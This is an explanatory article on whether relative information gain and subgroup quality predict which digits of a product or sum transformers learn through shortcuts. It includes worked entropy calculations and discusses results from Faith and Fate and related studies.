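# Predicting which input-output shortcuts transformers learn in arithmetic

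## Digits, entropy and what one digit reveals about another

A transformer, the type of neural network behind almost all large language models, reads a sequence of symbols and predicts the next one. Researchers often train small transformers on addition and multiplication because every question has exactly one right answer and a short program can generate millions of examples. A model can get the leading and last digits of a long product right even when the whole answer is wrong. *Faith and Fate* (Dziri, Lu and colleagues, 2023) suggests that this happens because some digits of an answer depend mostly on one or two digits of the question, so a model could learn those dependencies and skip the rest of the multiplication. The paper also proposes relative information gain, a score for finding such dependencies in advance that requires only the questions and their answers.

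Operands are the numbers being added or multiplied. A number's leading digit is its most significant digit, its last digit is its units digit, and the digits between them are its middle digits.

### One digit per step

Language models write in tokens, which are pieces of text from a fixed vocabulary. Each pass through the network computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The software uses these probabilities to choose one token, appends it to the text, and runs the next pass on the longer text. Models that work this way are called autoregressive. Training adjusts the network to lower its log loss (also called cross-entropy), which is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct token. With base-2 logarithms, the loss is measured in bits. It is 0 bits if the correct token had probability 1, 1 bit if it had probability 1/2, and 3.32 bits if it had probability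 1/10, as in a blind guess among ten digits.

The number of passes a model needs to write a number depends on its vocabulary. *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision* (Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann, 2026) gives the example 347 + 231 = 578. Models with one token per digit, such as Qwen 2, Mistral and Gemma 2, write 5, 7 and 8 in separate passes. PaLM and the early Llama models also used single-digit tokens, according to *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026). Llama 3, Pythia and OLMo 2 have a single token for 578, so they must produce all three digits in one pass.

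With digit tokens, the probability of the whole answer is a product:

P(578 | question) = P(5 | question) × P(7 | question, 5) × P(8 | question, 5, 7)

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the loss on the answer is the sum of the losses on its three digits. Each digit is a ten-way prediction with its own error signal, so we can study separately how hard each one is to predict and what it depends on. A model with a single token for 578 makes a single 1,000-way choice, and if it answers 579, the loss gives no credit for the two correct digits. A uniform random guess has a one in a thousand chance of being right under both schemes.

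To find out how much this matters, Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann trained four-layer transformers from scratch on three-digit addition and varied the tokens of the question and the tokens of the answer independently. They had the networks handle numbers with the last digit first. The training curves followed the format of the answer, whatever the format of the question. Networks that read and wrote digits solved every test problem, while networks that read and wrote whole numbers solved 85.3%. The mixed cases are less tidy than the training curves suggest, since digits in and whole numbers out gave 98.9%, and the reverse gave 98.6%. (All of these figures come from the five best checkpoints in each condition, which flatters the unreliable ones.)

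Quirke and Barez (2023), in *Understanding Addition in Transformers*, plotted a separate loss curve for each answer digit as a one-layer transformer learned five-digit addition. They found that the network learned each digit "semi-independently". It learned the leading digit of the six-digit answer, which can only be 0 or 1, much sooner than the rest. Qiu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining and Tuning Transformer-based LLMs in Arithmetic Tasks with Human Strategies*, found similar curves for addition and for multiplication by a single digit.

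A model that gives its answer as a single token may still compute it digit by digit. *Modular Arithmetic* (Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2025) located groups of neurons in Llama 3 8B that each affect one digit position. Replacing the units group's activity on 347 + 231 with its activity on 261 + 512, which equals 773, changed the model's answer from 578 to 573. Such replacements succeeded in 51% of addition problems for the units digit and 33% for the tens. The test problems involved no carries, the amounts that pass from one column to the next, which are the main reason digits are only semi-independent.

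Treating each answer digit as a separate problem ignores the order in which the model writes them. A model that writes from left to right must write the leading digit before any of the columns whose carries might change it, so it cannot follow the schoolbook order unless the researcher reverses the digits. When it reaches the last digit, it can also use the answer digits it has already written. Relative information gain, as Dziri and colleagues apply it to multiplication, uses only the question's digits as predictors.

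### Shortcuts, in language and in arithmetic

Machine learning models sometimes succeed by using only part of the evidence. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) defines such shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more demanding conditions. In one of its examples, an image classifier recognizes cows on grass but misses them elsewhere because it had learned largely to detect the grass.

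The practice of scoring such cues in advance comes from work on language. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) measured how strongly single words are associated with each label in datasets where a system must decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or neither. Words such as "nobody" and "sleeping" were associated with contradiction, and a simple classifier that never saw the first sentence of each pair labelled 67% of one dataset correctly, against 34% for always choosing the most common label. The paper's association score, pointwise mutual information, compares how often a word and a label occur together with how often they would by chance. Its average over all combinations is the mutual information defined below.

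The definition of a shortcut by Geirhos and colleagues fits arithmetic rather badly. In their taxonomy, a shortcut passes ordinary tests but fails on data of a different kind. The rule "multiply the two last digits and keep the last digit of the result" is part of the correct method and never fails, for operands of any length. A rule that guesses the leading digit of a product from the leading digits of the operands is much closer to a shortcut in their sense. For arithmetic, it is more useful to call any rule a shortcut if it predicts part of the answer from a few input digits without carrying out the full procedure, whether or not the rule is ever wrong.

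### From entropy to a score between 0 and 1

Let Y be an output digit. Its entropy is the average log loss of a predictor that has the correct probabilities for Y and no other evidence:

H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y)

The sum runs over the values that Y can take. A digit that takes all ten values equally often has log₂ 10 = 3.32 bits of entropy, a fair coin has one bit, and a digit that is always 0 has none. Uneven probabilities lower the entropy because a predictor can guess the more common values.

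Now let X be some part of the input, either one digit or several together. For each value of X, work out the entropy that Y still has. The average of these, weighted by how often each value of X occurs, is the conditional entropy H(Y|X). The difference between the two is the mutual information, also called information gain:

I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X)

It is never negative. Dividing it by the entropy that was there to begin with gives the score of Dziri and colleagues:

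relative information gain = (H(Y) − H(Y|X)) / H(Y)

A score of 0 means that X reveals nothing about Y, and a score of 1 means that X determines Y. Statisticians have long used this ratio, which they call the uncertainty coefficient. The base of the logarithm cancels out, so the natural logarithms that machine-learning software usually uses to compute losses give the same score as any other base.

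All the probabilities in these formulas come from how the researcher generates the questions. Qiu and colleagues, for instance, draw each operand digit independently, with all ten values equally likely. The calculation uses nothing about the network, such as its size, architecture or training time. The score can therefore serve as a forecast, but it can't account for any effect those factors have on what the network learns.

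### The last digit of a product

The last digit of a product depends only on the last digits of the operands. For example, 347 × 26 ends in the same digit as 7 × 6, because every other part of the multiplication contributes a multiple of ten. So we only need to consider the hundred equally likely pairs of last digits.

Of these hundred products, 27 end in 0. The digits 2, 4, 6 and 8 come up 12 times each, 5 comes up 9 times, and 1, 3, 7 and 9 come up 4 times each. These frequencies give H(Y) = 3.034 bits, below the 3.32 bits of a uniform digit.

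Suppose the last digit of one operand is known and the other is not.

- If it is 0, the product ends in 0, and the remaining entropy is 0 bits.
- If it is 5, the product ends in 0 or 5, equally often, which leaves 1 bit.
- If it is 2, 4, 6 or 8, the product ends in one of the five even digits, equally often, which leaves log₂ 5 = 2.322 bits.
- If it is 1, 3, 7 or 9, all ten endings are equally likely, which leaves 3.322 bits.

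In the last case, learning that an operand ends in 7 raises the uncertainty from 3.034 bits to 3.322. A single observation can do this, although the average uncertainty over all possible observations cannot rise. Here it happens because 0 was a fairly good guess before the 7 was known and no longer is.

The average is (0 + 1 + 4 × 2.322 + 4 × 3.322) / 10 = 2.358 bits. The gain is 3.034 − 2.358 = 0.676 bits, and the score is 0.676 / 3.034 = 0.223. When both last digits are known, no uncertainty remains, so the score is 1.

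Dziri and colleagues report the same 0.223 for every operand length they scored, from two to five digits, in a table that also covers the other digits of the product. Adding the tens digit of the same operand cannot change this score. Each operand's last digit alone gives 0.676 bits of information about the product's last digit, for a total of 1.353 bits, but the two together give 3.034 bits. The extra 1.68 bits, more than half of the information, are available only when both digits are known.

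Dividing by H(Y) makes it easier to compare output digits with different entropies, but the score no longer shows how many bits an input digit reveals. For example, an output digit with two equally likely values has one bit of entropy, so an input digit that scored 0.5 on it would reveal half a bit. That is less than the 0.676 bits behind the lower score of 0.223. Training reduces a loss measured in bits, so ranking shortcuts by score may not rank them by how much they reduce the loss.

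### Why the gain does not show up as accuracy

Although 0.223 is above zero, knowing one operand's last digit does not let a model guess right more often in this example. Without that digit, the best strategy is to always guess 0, which is right 27% of the time. The table shows that the best predictor that uses the digit is also right 27% of the time.

| Operand's last digit | Log loss when ignoring it (bits) | Log loss when using it (bits) | Best guess is right |
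|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.889 | 0 | 100% |
| 5 | 2.681 | 1 | 50% |
| 2, 4, 6 or 8 | 2.825 | 2.322 | 20% |
| 1, 3, 7 or 9 | 3.617 | 3.322 | 10% |
| Average over all ten digits | 3.034 | 2.358 | 27% |

In every row 0 is the most likely ending or tied for it, so knowing the digit never gives a reason to change the guess. It does change how confident the guess should be, and using it therefore lowers the log loss in all four rows, including the one for 1, 3, 7 and 9. Entropy rises in that row, but a predictor that ignored the digit would put 27% on 0 when its chance is now only 10%, leaving too little probability for the other endings.

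Accuracy shows the difference only if the model picks its answers at random according to their probabilities. In that case, having the operand digit raises accuracy from 14.5% to 27%. If the model always outputs the most probable digit, accuracy is 27% with or without the operand digit. Dziri and colleagues sampled their models' answers at random, though with a cutoff that removes the least likely tokens, so some information of this kind could have raised accuracy in their tests.

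The outcome also depends on the data in ways that are hard to guess. If the operands are single digits from 1 to 9, with 0 left out, the relative information gain falls slightly, to 0.201. Yet knowing one operand now raises the accuracy of the best guess from 15% to 21%, whereas before it gave no improvement.

Log loss is more relevant than accuracy for forecasting what a network will learn, because training minimizes log loss. Accuracy changes only when a different digit becomes the top choice, so it can't guide gradual adjustments to the network. *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information* (2021) notes that training with cross-entropy finds the model that maximizes the log-likelihood of the labels given the inputs. This is the same as minimizing the average log loss. The lowest average loss that any predictor can reach from X is H(Y|X), so mutual information is the amount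 of loss that an ideal learner could remove by using X.

A transformer may be unable to use all the information in its input. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) accounts for this by redefining conditional entropy as the smallest expected loss within a given family of models. This equals ordinary conditional entropy when the family is unrestricted, but can be higher when it is restricted, because those models may be unable to use some of the information. Relative information gain applies to the unrestricted case. The 0.676 bits are therefore available in principle, but the score does not predict whether a particular network will learn to use them, or how soon.

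### Addition, where one digit reveals nothing

With addition instead of multiplication, if one operand's last digit is fixed and the other's varies from 0 to 9, the last digit of the sum takes each of its ten values exactly once. Its entropy is therefore 3.322 bits whether or not one operand's last digit is known. The score is 0 for either operand's last digit alone and 1 for both together.

In *Competency Problems*, Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) defined a competency problem as a task in which no single input feature carries any information about the label, and all the information lies in how the features interact. They argued that language understanding should be treated as a competency problem, so that any correlation between a single word and a label counts as spurious. For example, "amazing" is associated with positive film reviews, but a competent reader would not judge a review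 by that word alone. The last digit of a sum fits their definition exactly, although their formal treatment covers only yes-or-no features and labels.

The last digit of a product violates the condition, and here Gardner and colleagues' verdict seems wrong for arithmetic. If an operand ends in 5, the product ends in 0 or 5 in every possible dataset, so the correlation is not an accident of sampling. They concede something similar in a footnote about grammar. A phrase beginning with "of" almost never attaches to a preceding verb "have", and they do not count this near-certain cue as an artifact.

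A score of 0 can mislead in the other direction. *Informativeness and Invariance* (Eisenstein, 2022) used a toy grammar to show that a feature can be uncorrelated with a label even though changing the feature would change the label. Addition is a clear example. Changing only the last digit of one operand always changes the last digit of the sum, but knowing that operand digit alone does not help predict the sum's last digit.

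A network learning multiplication can therefore lower its loss on the last digit by using one operand before it has learned anything about the other. When it learns addition, its loss on the last digit can only fall once it combines the two operands. In the other columns of a sum, it also needs the carry, because the column's two digits only narrow the result to two neighbouring values.

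## The claim that information gain forecasts shortcuts

Dziri and colleagues calculated relative information gain for multiplication and a small optimization problem. They then checked whether OpenAI's GPT-3, ChatGPT and GPT-4 did best on the parts of the answer with the highest gain.

If the forecast works, a researcher can tell in advance which parts of an answer a model could learn through a shortcut, and so which successes are weak evidence that the model can do the task. The tests ran from January to May 2023. OpenAI has since replaced all three models, so the results don't show what current systems can do. They still matter because later work on forecasting shortcuts starts from them.

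### The scores for multiplication

Dziri and colleagues scored products of two operands of equal length, from two digits to five. They gave every product twice as many digits as each operand, with a zero in front where necessary, so that 20 × 30 = 600 becomes 0600. These are the highest scores they found for one or two input digits:

| Known input digits | Output digit | Score, 2×2 digits | Score, 5×5 digits |
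|---|---|---|---|
| Both last digits | Last | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Both leading digits | Leading | 0.788 | 0.793 |
| One last digit | Last | 0.223 | 0.223 |
| First two digits of one operand | Leading | 0.213 | 0.211 |
| One leading digit | Leading | 0.198 | 0.199 |
| Both last digits | Second-last | 0.110 | 0.101 |
| Both leading digits | Second | 0.099 | 0.088 |
| Last two digits of one operand | Second-last | 0.032 | 0.036 |
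| Both second digits | Second | 0.025 | 0.016 |
| Both second-last digits | Second-last | 0.018 | 0.025 |

The scores hardly change with the length of the operands. The paper omits scores of 0.01 or less, and for operands of three digits or more, the remaining scores cover only the two digits at each end of the product. So any single digit or pair of digits in the question gives almost no information about the middle of a long product.

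The 0.79 for the leading digit is an average over different cases. If one operand begins with 4 and the other with 5, the product lies between 20 and 30 times a power of ten, so its leading digit is always 2. If both begin with 5, the product lies between 25 and 36 times a power of ten, and its leading digit is 2 or 3 about equally often. Averaged over all 81 pairs, knowing the operands' leading digits reduces the uncertainty about the product's leading digit from 2.91 bits to 0.60.

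The operands' last digits are much less useful for predicting the product's second-last digit. For 72 of the 100 possible pairs, all ten second-last digits remain equally likely (for operands of three digits or more). Most of the information gain comes from pairs in which both digits are even. For instance, operands ending in 4 and 6 always give an even second-last digit, as in 14 × 16 = 224 and 24 × 16 = 384.

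Dziri and colleagues used these scores to forecast that a model would learn to predict the first digit of a product from the first digits of the operands, and the last digit from the last digits. They also forecast that it would learn to predict the first two digits of the product from the first two digits of each operand, and the last two from the last two.

### What GPT-4 and ChatGPT got right

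Dziri and colleagues reported in a November 2023 blog post that GPT-4 got the whole answer right on 59% of problems with two three-digit operands and 4% of those with two four-digit operands. ChatGPT got 55% and 1% right, and essentially none with two five-digit operands.

The results were different for the ends of the answers. The table below gives each model's accuracy on parts of the answer for five-digit operands, with no worked examples in the prompt. For comparison, the middle columns give the accuracy of a predictor that always guesses the most common value, and of the best possible predictor that sees only the operand digits named, assuming all five-digit operands are equally likely.

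| Part of the answer | Most common guess | Best guess from a few operand digits | GPT-4 | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading digit | 24% | 70% (both leading digits) | 100% | 86% |
| First two digits | 3% | about 70% (first two of each) | 98% | 84% |
| Last digit | 27% | 100% (both last digits) | 100% | 90% |
| Last two digits | 5% | 100% (last two of each) | 63% | 80% |
| Number of digits | 83% | 96% (both leading digits) | 100% | 100% |
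| Number of trailing zeros | 73% | 96% (both last digits) | 97% | 87% |

The results for leading and last digits match what Dziri and colleagues had forecast. Both models got these digits right far more often than blind guessing would, although they almost never got the whole product right. The same pattern held when the prompt included five worked examples. Dziri and colleagues mention the same trend for GPT-3 but print figures only for a version they had fine-tuned to write out its steps. That version got the leading digit right half the time and the last digit right 64% of the time.

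The paper has no scores for the last two rows, and describes them as other patterns that the models had learned. Some of that success is less impressive than it looks. Most products of two five-digit numbers have ten digits, so a model that always wrote ten digits would get the length right 83% of the time, and 73% of products have no trailing zeros. The scores also partly reflect the number of digits, because the padded leading digit is 0 exactly when the product has nine digits.

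The authors did not report how often each middle digit was right. Whole answers were nearly always wrong, so some middle digits must have been wrong, but this tests the forecast for those digits only indirectly. *Dissecting Multiplication in Transformers* (2024) provides a more direct test, using small transformers trained on five-digit by one-digit multiplication. They learned the units digit and the leading digit much faster than the four between them, and with less noise. The paper's explanation is that the middle digits need more work, since computing each one requires using a carry from one column and producing another for the next. Information gain predicts the same result here, so the learning curves can't be used to decide between the two explanations.

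### Better than the forecast patterns allow

A score of 0.79 does not mean an accuracy of 79%, and one can't be converted into the other using the formula. To get an accuracy, we have to take the most probable result for each of the 81 pairs of leading digits. This gives 80% for the padded leading digit, which is close to 0.79 only by coincidence. But models don't write the padding zero, and the accuracy for the first digit they do write is 70%.

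GPT-4 got that digit right practically every time and ChatGPT 86% of the time, so neither can have relied on the two leading digits alone. Knowing the first two digits of each operand would raise the limit to about 96%, still below GPT-4's accuracy. The gap is wider for the first two digits of the product. The pattern that Dziri and colleagues forecast would get them right about 70% of the time, against 98% for GPT-4 and 84% for ChatGPT. GPT-4 was in effect estimating the size of the product fairly precisely, and it must have used the third digits of the operands or later ones.

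The forecast could be defended on the grounds that the paper claims only that models learn the forecast patterns "and other patterns as well", and that a longer run of leading digits is the same pattern taken further. That seems fair, but a forecast that allows any number of leading digits is much weaker than the one in the paper's table, since more digits always give at least as much information.

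The last two digits of each operand determine the last two digits of the product exactly, yet GPT-4 got these right only 63% of the time. Its last digit was almost never wrong, so nearly all of the errors were in the second-last digit. The second-last digit has a slightly higher score in the table than the second digit (0.101 against 0.088), but GPT-4 was far more accurate on the second digit. ChatGPT got the last two digits right 80% of the time, although it was otherwise no better than GPT-4 and usually worse. The score doesn't depend on the model, so it cannot explain that difference.

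### Digits that the model has already written

The score also doesn't account for the answer digits that the model has already written. If two operands both begin with 5, the first two digits of their product can be anything from 25 to 35, so the second digit could be any digit from 0 to 9. Once the model has written a leading 2, only 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9 remain. The operands' leading digits are therefore more useful for predicting the second digit than their score of 0.088 suggests, provided that the model got the product's leading digit right.

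Gambardella, Iwasawa and Matsuo (2024) found that earlier digits affect how the language models they tested predict even the last digit of a product. The models could often predict the first digit correctly and confidently, but often failed on the last digit, which requires only a one-digit multiplication. When the researchers supplied all the correct higher digits, the models became more confident in the correct last digit.

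Both findings fit the forecast poorly. Unlike the leading digit, the last digit has a perfect score, so it should have been the easier of the two. A model that reliably multiplied the two last digits would also have gained nothing from seeing the rest of the answer. The data contained the rule, but these models had apparently not learned to apply it with confidence.

Dziri and colleagues define the score more broadly than they use it. They represent a calculation as a graph in which each intermediate value is a node, with arrows from the values that produced it. Relative information gain can then measure how much any node depends on any of the nodes before it, including carries. *Shattered Compositionality* (2026) later applied this idea to carries by tracking mutual information conditional on the carry. Even the broader definition misses the example above, because in long multiplication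 the leading digit is written before the second digit but is not used to compute it.

### A second task, choosing numbers that are not neighbours

In the optimization problem, the input is a list of whole numbers from −5 to 5, and the task is to select the numbers with the largest sum without selecting any two that are neighbours in the list. For 4, 5, 3, the answer is the 4 and the 3, which total 7, more than the 5 alone. The output has one entry for each number, showing whether it is selected. Programmers solve such problems with dynamic programming, a method that builds the answer from the answers to shorter lists.

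With only two numbers, we can work out the score by hand. There are 121 equally likely lists. The correct answer includes the first number if it is at least 0 and at least as large as the second, which happens in 51 lists, so the first output has 0.982 bits of entropy. The answer never includes the first number if it is negative and always includes it if it is 5. For values from 0 to 4, the answer depends on the second number. Knowing the first number leaves 0.355 bits of entropy on average, so the score is (0.982 − 0.355) / 0.982 = 0.64, as Dziri and colleagues report. Selecting the first number whenever it isn't negative gives the right first output in 106 of the 121 lists.

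For lists of four to ten numbers, the first number scores 0.69 on the first output and the last number scores about 0.61 on the last output. Those in the middle mostly score from 0.44 to 0.53. Numbers at the ends are easier to judge because they have only one neighbour. Adding neighbours to the input raises the scores to about 0.97 for the first three numbers on the first output, and to 0.95 for the last three on the last output.

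The gap between the first and last outputs comes from how ties are broken. The problem is the same read forwards or backwards, so without ties, the two outputs would have equal scores. When several selections have the same sum, the tie-breaking rule favours the earlier numbers, which makes the first output a little more predictable from the first number. A different rule would have changed the forecast.

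All three test conditions that Dziri and colleagues plot agree with the forecast for the first output. GPT-3 got it right more often than any other output, both with a few examples in the prompt and after fine-tuning, and for GPT-4 it was consistently among the easiest. This is weaker support than it seems, because the model writes the first output before it has made any mistakes that could mislead it. GPT-3 also tended to write lists that were too short, which would have lowered its accuracy on the later entries.

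The last entry in GPT-4's output is a better test. Its information gain is higher than that of the middle entries, and it was among the easiest for GPT-4, although the model wrote out its steps first in this test. If errors simply accumulated as the model wrote, the last entry should have been one of the worst. This is perhaps the result in the paper that most favours information gain over the obvious alternatives.

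### Whether the patterns are spurious

Dziri and colleagues call the link between leading digits a "spurious pattern". In machine learning, "spurious" usually describes a regularity that holds in the training data but is not part of the rule that defines the task. They don't apply the term directly to the last-digit pattern, which they say holds "in all cases" because of modular arithmetic. But they conclude from both patterns that models map a few input digits straight to the output and skip the reasoning that the task requires.

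A model that finds the last digit of a product from the last digits of the two factors skips no steps of the correct method. In the paper's example, 7 × 49 = 343, only 7 × 9 = 63 affects the final 3. The model may have memorized the hundred possible cases, but children also memorize the multiplication table to do long multiplication.

The product's leading digit is a harder case, because the operands' leading digits support both a bound and a guess. If both operands begin with 5, the product always lies between 25 and 36, each followed by the same number of zeros. A guess about where it falls within those limits depends on the training data. Suppose a model is trained only on two-digit operands from 50 to 54. All of their products begin with 2, since even 54 × 54 is only 2,916. If the model learns to predict a leading 2 whenever both operands begin with 5, it will be wrong about every pair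 of operands from 55 to 59, because 55 × 55 is already 3,025. This rule is a shortcut in the full sense of Geirhos and colleagues, and "spurious" is a reasonable word for it.

If the training data covers all operands evenly, the same guess becomes an ordinary estimate with a known error rate, like those people make when they check a bill. Dziri and colleagues wrote in their blog post that "there is nothing wrong with learning shortcuts", but added that people can tell when and how to use them, a skill language models seem to lack. They also recommend transformers for tasks like finding the most significant digit of a product, because it doesn't require the whole calculation.

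They therefore object to using an estimate where the question calls for an exact answer. This objection is stronger than the word "spurious" suggests. When asked to multiply two five-digit numbers, GPT-4 typically produced a number of the right length, with the right digits at both ends and errors in between. A reader who checked only the ends would have thought the answer was correct.

### From partial answers to a "false illusion"

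Dziri and colleagues conclude more broadly that models which predict outputs in this way are "giving a false illusion of performing compositional reasoning". Compositional reasoning means solving a problem by working through its steps and combining the results. They accessed GPT-3, ChatGPT and GPT-4 through OpenAI's interface and judged them by what they wrote. A correct last digit doesn't show whether the model multiplied two digits, recalled the result or worked out the entire product.

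Shortcuts at the ends of a product also cannot explain the answers that GPT-4 got completely right. With three-digit operands, the product has five or six digits, so one or two lie between the first two and the last two. A model that knew all four outer digits and guessed the rest at random would get the whole answer right less than 3% of the time, but GPT-4 did so 59% of the time. It must have had some way of finding the middle digits of these shorter products, but the scores in the table give no indication of what it was.

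To explain the fully correct answers, Dziri and colleagues examined the training data. They took the steps a model had written for a test problem and traced each intermediate value back to everything it depended on. In 7 × 49, for example, the carry of 6 depends on the 7, the 9 and their product, 63. They then counted how often the same chain of steps, from the original digits to that value, had occurred in training. These chains were more common in the training data for problems the model answered correctly than for those it got wrong. The researchers concluded that the models were matching pieces of a problem to pieces seen in training, and named this linearized subgraph matching.

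Information gain measures how strongly a digit of the question is tied to a digit of the answer. It would be the same for a training set of a thousand problems or a billion drawn in the same way. Alexis Gallagher (2024), in *Transformers as fuzzy pattern matchers*, a post for the AI lab Answer.AI, describes it as roughly a count of how often similar patterns appeared in training. That is a different measure, because the frequency of a chain of steps depends on the examples the model happened to see.

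The frequency result is more relevant to whole answers than the digit scores are, but it is still a correlation. Long chains of steps are rarer in any training set than short ones and also give a model more chances to make a mistake. A model that had learned the correct procedure but sometimes made mistakes carrying it out would also do better on problems made up of common pieces, if practice made it more reliable on them. Separating recall from practice would require changing how often particular chains occur in training while keeping the problems equally difficult.

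A different experiment provides the best evidence that the models had not learned a general method. Dziri and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplication questions with their answers. It became nearly perfect on new problems of the sizes it had trained on, but its accuracy fell sharply on larger ones. Training for 420,000 steps, which cost about $50,000, did not improve its accuracy on the larger problems. To test whether the way numbers were split into tokens caused the failure, they also trained GPT-2 XL from scratch on 90 million examples with one token per digit, and it still failed on three-digit operands.

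A person who had learned long multiplication could apply it to longer numbers, so these failures are strong evidence that GPT-3 had not learned the method in the same form. But they do not show that it was using the shortcuts in the score table, because a model could also fail if it had learned genuine steps only for the digit positions it had seen.

Gallagher raises a related doubt about how general the explanation is. He cites a 2024 study in which McLeish and colleagues gave transformers a better way to track each digit's place in a number. Their models could then add numbers much longer than any in their training data, although the change helped multiplication less. Gallagher asks why changing how transformers represent position would help addition so much if matching remembered pieces were a basic limit of transformers.

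Dziri and colleagues argued only that transformers "could be inherently limited" on such problems. A general limit now looks unlikely, at least for multiplication. The University of Chicago's *Why can't powerful LLMs learn multiplication?* reports that a two-layer transformer that had completely failed under ordinary training reached 99% accuracy once researchers added one training objective. That change did not alter the information that the digits of the questions and answers carried about each other.

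## The claim that models learn the rules with the fewest digits first

Relative information gain does not explain why a model would learn a two-digit rule before a four-digit one. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) propose an explanation in *Language Models Are Symbolic Learners in Arithmetic*, first posted in 2024 and later revised. They call language models "greedy symbolic learners" that learn the rules with the fewest input digits first and turn to longer ones only when errors remain. On this view, a model that multiplies well has learned many mappings from digits to digits rather than the procedure of multiplication, and it learns the middle digits of a product last because no short mapping predicts them.

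The idea comes from Solomonoff induction, a method of prediction that considers every program that could have produced the data and gives shorter programs more weight. No computer can carry it out in full. Deng and colleagues replace program length with the number of input digits a rule uses, which is easy to count.

### Scoring a rule by setting the other digits to zero

A subgroup is a chosen set of input digits paired with one output digit. Its quality is the accuracy of one particular rule, which works as follows:

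1. Keep the chosen digits and replace every other digit in the question with zero.
2. Multiply the two numbers that result.
3. Check whether the output digit in question matches the same digit of the true product.

The share of questions on which it matches is the subgroup quality.

For example, 27 × 38 = 1026. Keeping only the last digits gives 7 × 8 = 56, which has the correct last digit. Keeping only the leading digits gives 20 × 30 = 600, or 0600 with four digits, so this rule gives a leading 0 when the true digit is 1.

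In 48 × 39 = 1872, the last digits give 8 × 9 = 72, which has the correct last digit, and the leading digits give 40 × 30 = 1200, which has the correct first digit. The second-last digit, 7, is harder. The products 40 × 9 = 360 and 8 × 30 = 240 both have the wrong tens digit. The product 8 × 9 = 72 has the right one, but only because the other two products, 360 and 240, happen to add up to 600, which doesn't change the tens digit. Deng and colleagues use this problem to illustrate that no single pair of digits determines the second-last digit, and such coincidences make little difference over many questions.

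For each output digit, they then take the best quality that any set of k input digits achieves. With operands from 10 to 99, there are 8,100 possible questions, few enough to count. The best rule for the last digit is right 27% of the time with one input digit and always right with two. For the second-last digit, the best rule is right 11% of the time with one digit, 17% with two and 19% with three, and only all four digits give 100%. A model that prefers short rules should therefore learn the last digit early and the second-last digit late. (For long operands this search becomes expensive, because each extra input digit doubles the number of sets.)

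### What the zeros leave out

Replacing the unknown digits with zeros can only make the product smaller. For example, 29 × 39 = 1131, but 20 × 30 = 600, so the rule again predicts a leading 0 instead of a 1. The rule is still usually right for leading digits 2 and 3, since 88 of the 100 possible products are below 1,000.

When both operands begin with 7, the rule computes 70 × 70 = 4,900 and always predicts a 4. Only three of the 100 products begin with 4 (70 × 70, 70 × 71 and 71 × 70), while 87 begin with 5. The rule is therefore right 3% of the time, although predicting 5 from the same two leading digits would be right 87% of the time. Deng and colleagues make the same error in one of their own illustrations. They approximate 93 × 47 as 3,600 to show how tightly the leading digits constrain the answer, but the product is 4,371.

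Subgroup quality is thus the accuracy of one fixed predictor, and another predictor that uses the same digits may be more accurate. The table compares subgroup quality with the accuracy of the best possible guess from those digits and with the relative information gain of Dziri and colleagues, for operands from 10 to 99 and products written with four digits.

| Known input digits | Output digit | Subgroup quality | Best possible guess | Relative information gain |
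|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both last digits | Last | 100% | 100% | 1.000 |
| One last digit | Last | 27% | 27% | 0.223 |
| Both leading digits | Leading | 58% | 79% | 0.788 |
| One leading digit | Leading | 18% | 28% | 0.198 |
| Both last digits | Second-last | 12% | 16% | 0.110 |
| Leading digit of one, last digit of the other | Second-last | 17% | 17% | 0.030 |

The zeros understate the leading digit most. Knowing one operand's leading digit even gives a lower quality than always guessing 1, which is right 24% of the time. This flaw doesn't affect the main forecast, because a fairer predictor would raise the leading digit's score much more than the second-last digit's, and the digits at the two ends would stand out even more.

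The two scores give different forecasts for training when a rule uses only one operand's last digit. The rule treats the other operand as zero, so it always predicts 0 and its quality stays at 27%. By this measure, a model gains nothing on the product's last digit until it uses both operands. The information gain is 0.676 bits, so by that measure a model can make progress using one operand. The loss curve could help test these forecasts. If the loss on the product's last digit paused near 2.36 bits before falling to zero, that would suggest that the network had first learned to use one operand alone.

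The scores also rank different pairs of digits highest for predicting the second-last digit. Relative information gain is highest for the two last digits because they rule out half of the possible answers when both are even. Subgroup quality is highest for the mixed pair in the last row. That pair usually gives very little information, but its rule is exactly right whenever the missing last digit is 0, which happens one time in ten. Since training lowers log loss, information gain seems the better guide here, although both pairs are poor predictors.

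### The U-shaped accuracy

To test their forecast, Deng and colleagues fine-tuned two open models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, on multiplying numbers with three to five digits. They used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. They put a space between digits so that each digit became its own token, and had the models answer without writing out steps. The training sets ranged from 6,480 to 64,800 questions.

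The models got more than 95% of the digits right at both ends of the product but only about 10% in the middle, which is no better than guessing. The accuracies form a U when plotted by position. The best subgroup quality with two input digits also forms a U, and Deng and colleagues take the match as evidence that the models learned the short rules first.

The claim fits the leading digit less well. As with GPT-4, the accuracy is too high for a rule that uses only the leading digit of each operand. A model needs roughly the first two digits of each operand, four in all, to get above 95%. Four digits, the last two of each operand, also determine the second-last digit of the product exactly, so the two output digits should be about equally hard if difficulty depended only on the number of input digits needed. But GPT-4 had no trouble with the leading digit of five-digit products and often got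 the second-last one wrong.

A likely reason is that a model can improve on the leading digit gradually, since each additional input digit narrows the range of the product a little further. For the second-last digit, a rule that uses three of the four necessary digits is still wrong about four times in five, so the model gains little in training until the rule is complete. Deng and colleagues' score reflects this difference because they track quality at every k, but their claim about the fewest digits leaves it out.

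The amount of training data might also explain the bottom of the U. There are 810,000 questions with two three-digit operands and 8.1 billion with two five-digit operands, so even the largest training set covered only 8% of the three-digit questions and less than 0.001% of the five-digit ones. A model might fail on the middle digits after so few examples, whatever kind of rule it prefers. To support the second half of the claim, that models move on to longer rules later, a researcher has to watch a model learn the middle digits.

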